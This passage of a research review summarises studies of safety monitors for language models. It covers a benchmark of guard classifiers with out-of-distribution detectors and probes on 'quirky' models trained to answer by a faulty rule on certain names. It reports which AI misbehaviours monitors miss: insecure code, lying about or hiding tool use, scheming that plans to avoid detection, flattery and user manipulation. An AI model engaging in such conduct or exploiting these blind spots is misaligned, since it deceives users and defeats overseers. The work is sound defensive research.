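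Darrin and colleagues warn that likelihood tends to remove unfamiliar sentences that the model translates well. Their evidence is that likelihood's correlation with one measure of quality, BERTScore, was 0.25 on familiar text and −0.23 on unfamiliar text. The correlation did not reverse with their other two measures, though it dropped from 0.28 to 0.06 with BLEU and from 0.44 to 0.23 with COMET. The warning also conflicts with their own filtering results, where using likelihood raised the average BLEU of the remaining unfamiliar translations from 30.8 to 35.0.

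### Misbehaviour that a safety classifier has not seen

A general assistant's output may be bad because it is inaccurate, harmful or deceptive. Developers often run a safety classifier, or guard model, that estimates how likely each conversation is to be unsafe. The classifier may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data, and an OOD detector could in principle catch them.

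Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. Existing guard models have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of misbehaviour for testing.

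Four of the seven kinds have unfamiliar prompts: jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), false reports about software tools, hidden use of such tools, and coding requests that the assistant answers with insecure code. The other three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar responses: scheming (the assistant's visible reasoning sets out a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection), extreme flattery, and subtle attempts to control the user.

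The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the classifier's final-layer activations, at the last token, on the same conversations. The combined score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the system catches. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, with models built on Gemma 2 9B.

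| Conversations | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
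| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average reported | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The averages that Feng and colleagues report include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. For unseen misbehaviour alone, the average caught by the system with both detectors falls from 46% to 39%. The improvement over the classifier alone is seven or eight points either way.

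Nearly all of that improvement comes from jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and control. The system still missed almost all the insecure code and deception about tools. The classifier, whether alone or combined with both detectors, caught less of the insecure code than the 1% that a monitor would catch by flagging 1% of conversations at random.

### Why the detectors miss insecure code

Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's results to averaging, which hides short anomalies. A flattering response is full of unusual words, but when an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are out of place. The same probably applies to insecure code. In one example, an assistant completes a car-maintenance app with code that differs from the safe version by a few characters. The code inserts text from a web address directly into a database command, which could let an attacker delete every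 record.

In a plot of activations from a larger classifier, built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Flattery and control also lay near that line, so they looked familiar by Mahalanobis distance. The classifier had only learned to separate safe from unsafe, and its activations can discard distinctions that don't help with that. Li and colleagues made the same objection to feature distances in image classifiers.

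This helps explain which kinds of misbehaviour benefit from the distance, but it does not explain the near-zero recall. Insecure code lay far from the line, so by this reasoning the distance should have caught it, but with the larger classifier, adding the distance raised recall only from 0.0% to 3.2%. A conversation can evidently look distinct in a two-dimensional plot and still fall short of a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

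### How robust the improvement is

The gain from the Mahalanobis distance depends on which activations it uses. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, taking activations from either the original language model or the classifier and combining tokens in one of three ways. The version in the table averaged 44.8%, while the other five averaged 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the classifier's 38.8%. They seem to have compared the versions on the test conversations, so 44.8% may overstate how well the method would detect misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

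How much the distance helps also depends on the threshold. It added only about one point to average recall at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but twelve points at 2%. The effect of model size was less predictable. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier plus both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter one alone (36.7% versus 36.0%). But with Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings did not suit that model.

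An ensemble of five classifiers averaged 37.1%, no better than a single classifier. Its members' outputs were highly correlated, much as reward models in an ensemble often share their errors.

The alternative to OOD detection is to label more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven unseen kinds and tested each classifier on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the held-out kind was 52%, against 39% for the original classifier with both detectors. The difference is partly because the two kinds of deception about tools are similar, so training on one helps with the other. Leaving out those two kinds narrows the gap to 58% against 54%. The extra labels helped most with scheming, where recall rose to 82%, but the detectors did better on jailbreaks. Recall on insecure code stayed at 2%.

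### Twenty Swahili conversations

To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, including a knock-knock joke about a banana and an orange. The classifier alone flagged none of them. The system flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance.

The system flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. This is nearly perfect OOD detection, since the reference conversations were in English, but almost every conversation would be a false alarm if flags were treated as warnings of misbehaviour. The same system flagged 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was about 55 times as likely to flag a harmless conversation in Swahili as a harmful piece of code.

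A false alarm rate of 1% on familiar conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in use. If 2% of an operator's traffic were harmless text as unfamiliar as the Swahili, the overall rate would be about 3%, and two thirds of the false alarms would affect the small group of users behind that text.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The Mahalanobis formula shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose that $N$ English conversations have variance 1 in some direction, and that $m$ Swahili ones lie a distance $\delta$ away in that direction. Including them raises the variance to about $1 + (m/N)\,\delta^2$, so the squared distance of a new Swahili conversation becomes roughly

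$$\frac{\delta^2}{1 + (m/N)\,\delta^2}$$

which can never exceed $N/m$. With 10,000 English conversations, 20 Swahili ones and $\delta = 100$, the squared distance falls from 10,000 to 476.

The experiment shows that an operator can remove a known source of false alarms with just 20 examples. But someone first has to notice the problem and find a person who can read the text and confirm that it is harmless. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same examples would help with Finnish or Zulu, so each new kind of harmless text may need its own fix.

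More seriously, the study did not test harmful conversations in Swahili. The larger variance reduces the distance of anything in the same direction, whether it is a joke or instructions for making a weapon, so after the repair, catching harmful Swahili would depend mostly on the classifier. The classifier flagged none of the harmless Swahili, which could mean that it handles the language well or that it rates nearly everything in Swahili as safe.

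One other method avoided most of these false alarms. Feng and colleagues prompted an instruction-following model to rate its certainty that a conversation was acceptable, and added this rating to the classifier's score. Average recall rose only to 41.2%, but the system flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

### Models that answer in two ways

Some failures might not show in the text. A model could answer an ordinary question by an unreliable method and still produce a normal-looking response. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks the model's activations for signs of this.

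Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for testing the idea. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

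Their detector uses probes, small linear classifiers that predict from one layer's activations whether Alice would call a statement true. The probes' outputs at all layers form a feature vector. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to these vectors for Alice's easy questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With the best types of probe, the detector had an average AUROC of about 0.95 over 11 tasks. It did worst on naming capitals, identifying authors and answering science questions, with AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. On those tasks, the models' behaviour differed less between the two names.

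These results are flawed evidence about hidden behaviour because every prompt in the reference data contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by responding to the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose made this harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) by giving 16 names to each way of answering. The reference data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names.

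Detection became harder on nearly every task. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance varied widely between tasks, as shown by the AUROCs below, which are averaged over many kinds of detector.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Is a city's population above a threshold? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
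| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two sets of names on hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, so the detectors failed there because they had little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and reviews, and the detectors still performed at chance. Mistral's answers on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) hardly depended on the name, yet the detectors separated the two sets of prompts well, so they must have responded to something other than a change in behaviour.

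Trying a different detector seldom helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on neighbouring points, and at 0.99 with those of one that counts features never active in the reference data. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the network affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve detection. A method that could also use unlabelled test questions did better, with an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, but it requires a collection of the anomalies, which an operator would not have the first time a model misbehaved.

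Even with a high AUROC here, choosing a threshold would still be a problem. Both studies fitted their detectors to easy questions and then compared two sets of hard ones. A threshold that passes most easy questions might flag nearly all hard questions, including those the model answers properly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which AUROC does not measure.

Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether Alice's method and Bob's rule give the same answer. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a slightly higher AUROC where the answers agreed (0.83 versus 0.79 for Mistral, and 0.75 versus 0.71 for Llama), whereas a detector that responded to wrong answers should do better where they differ. An operator who withheld every flagged answer would therefore lose Bob's correct answers at least as often as the wrong ones.
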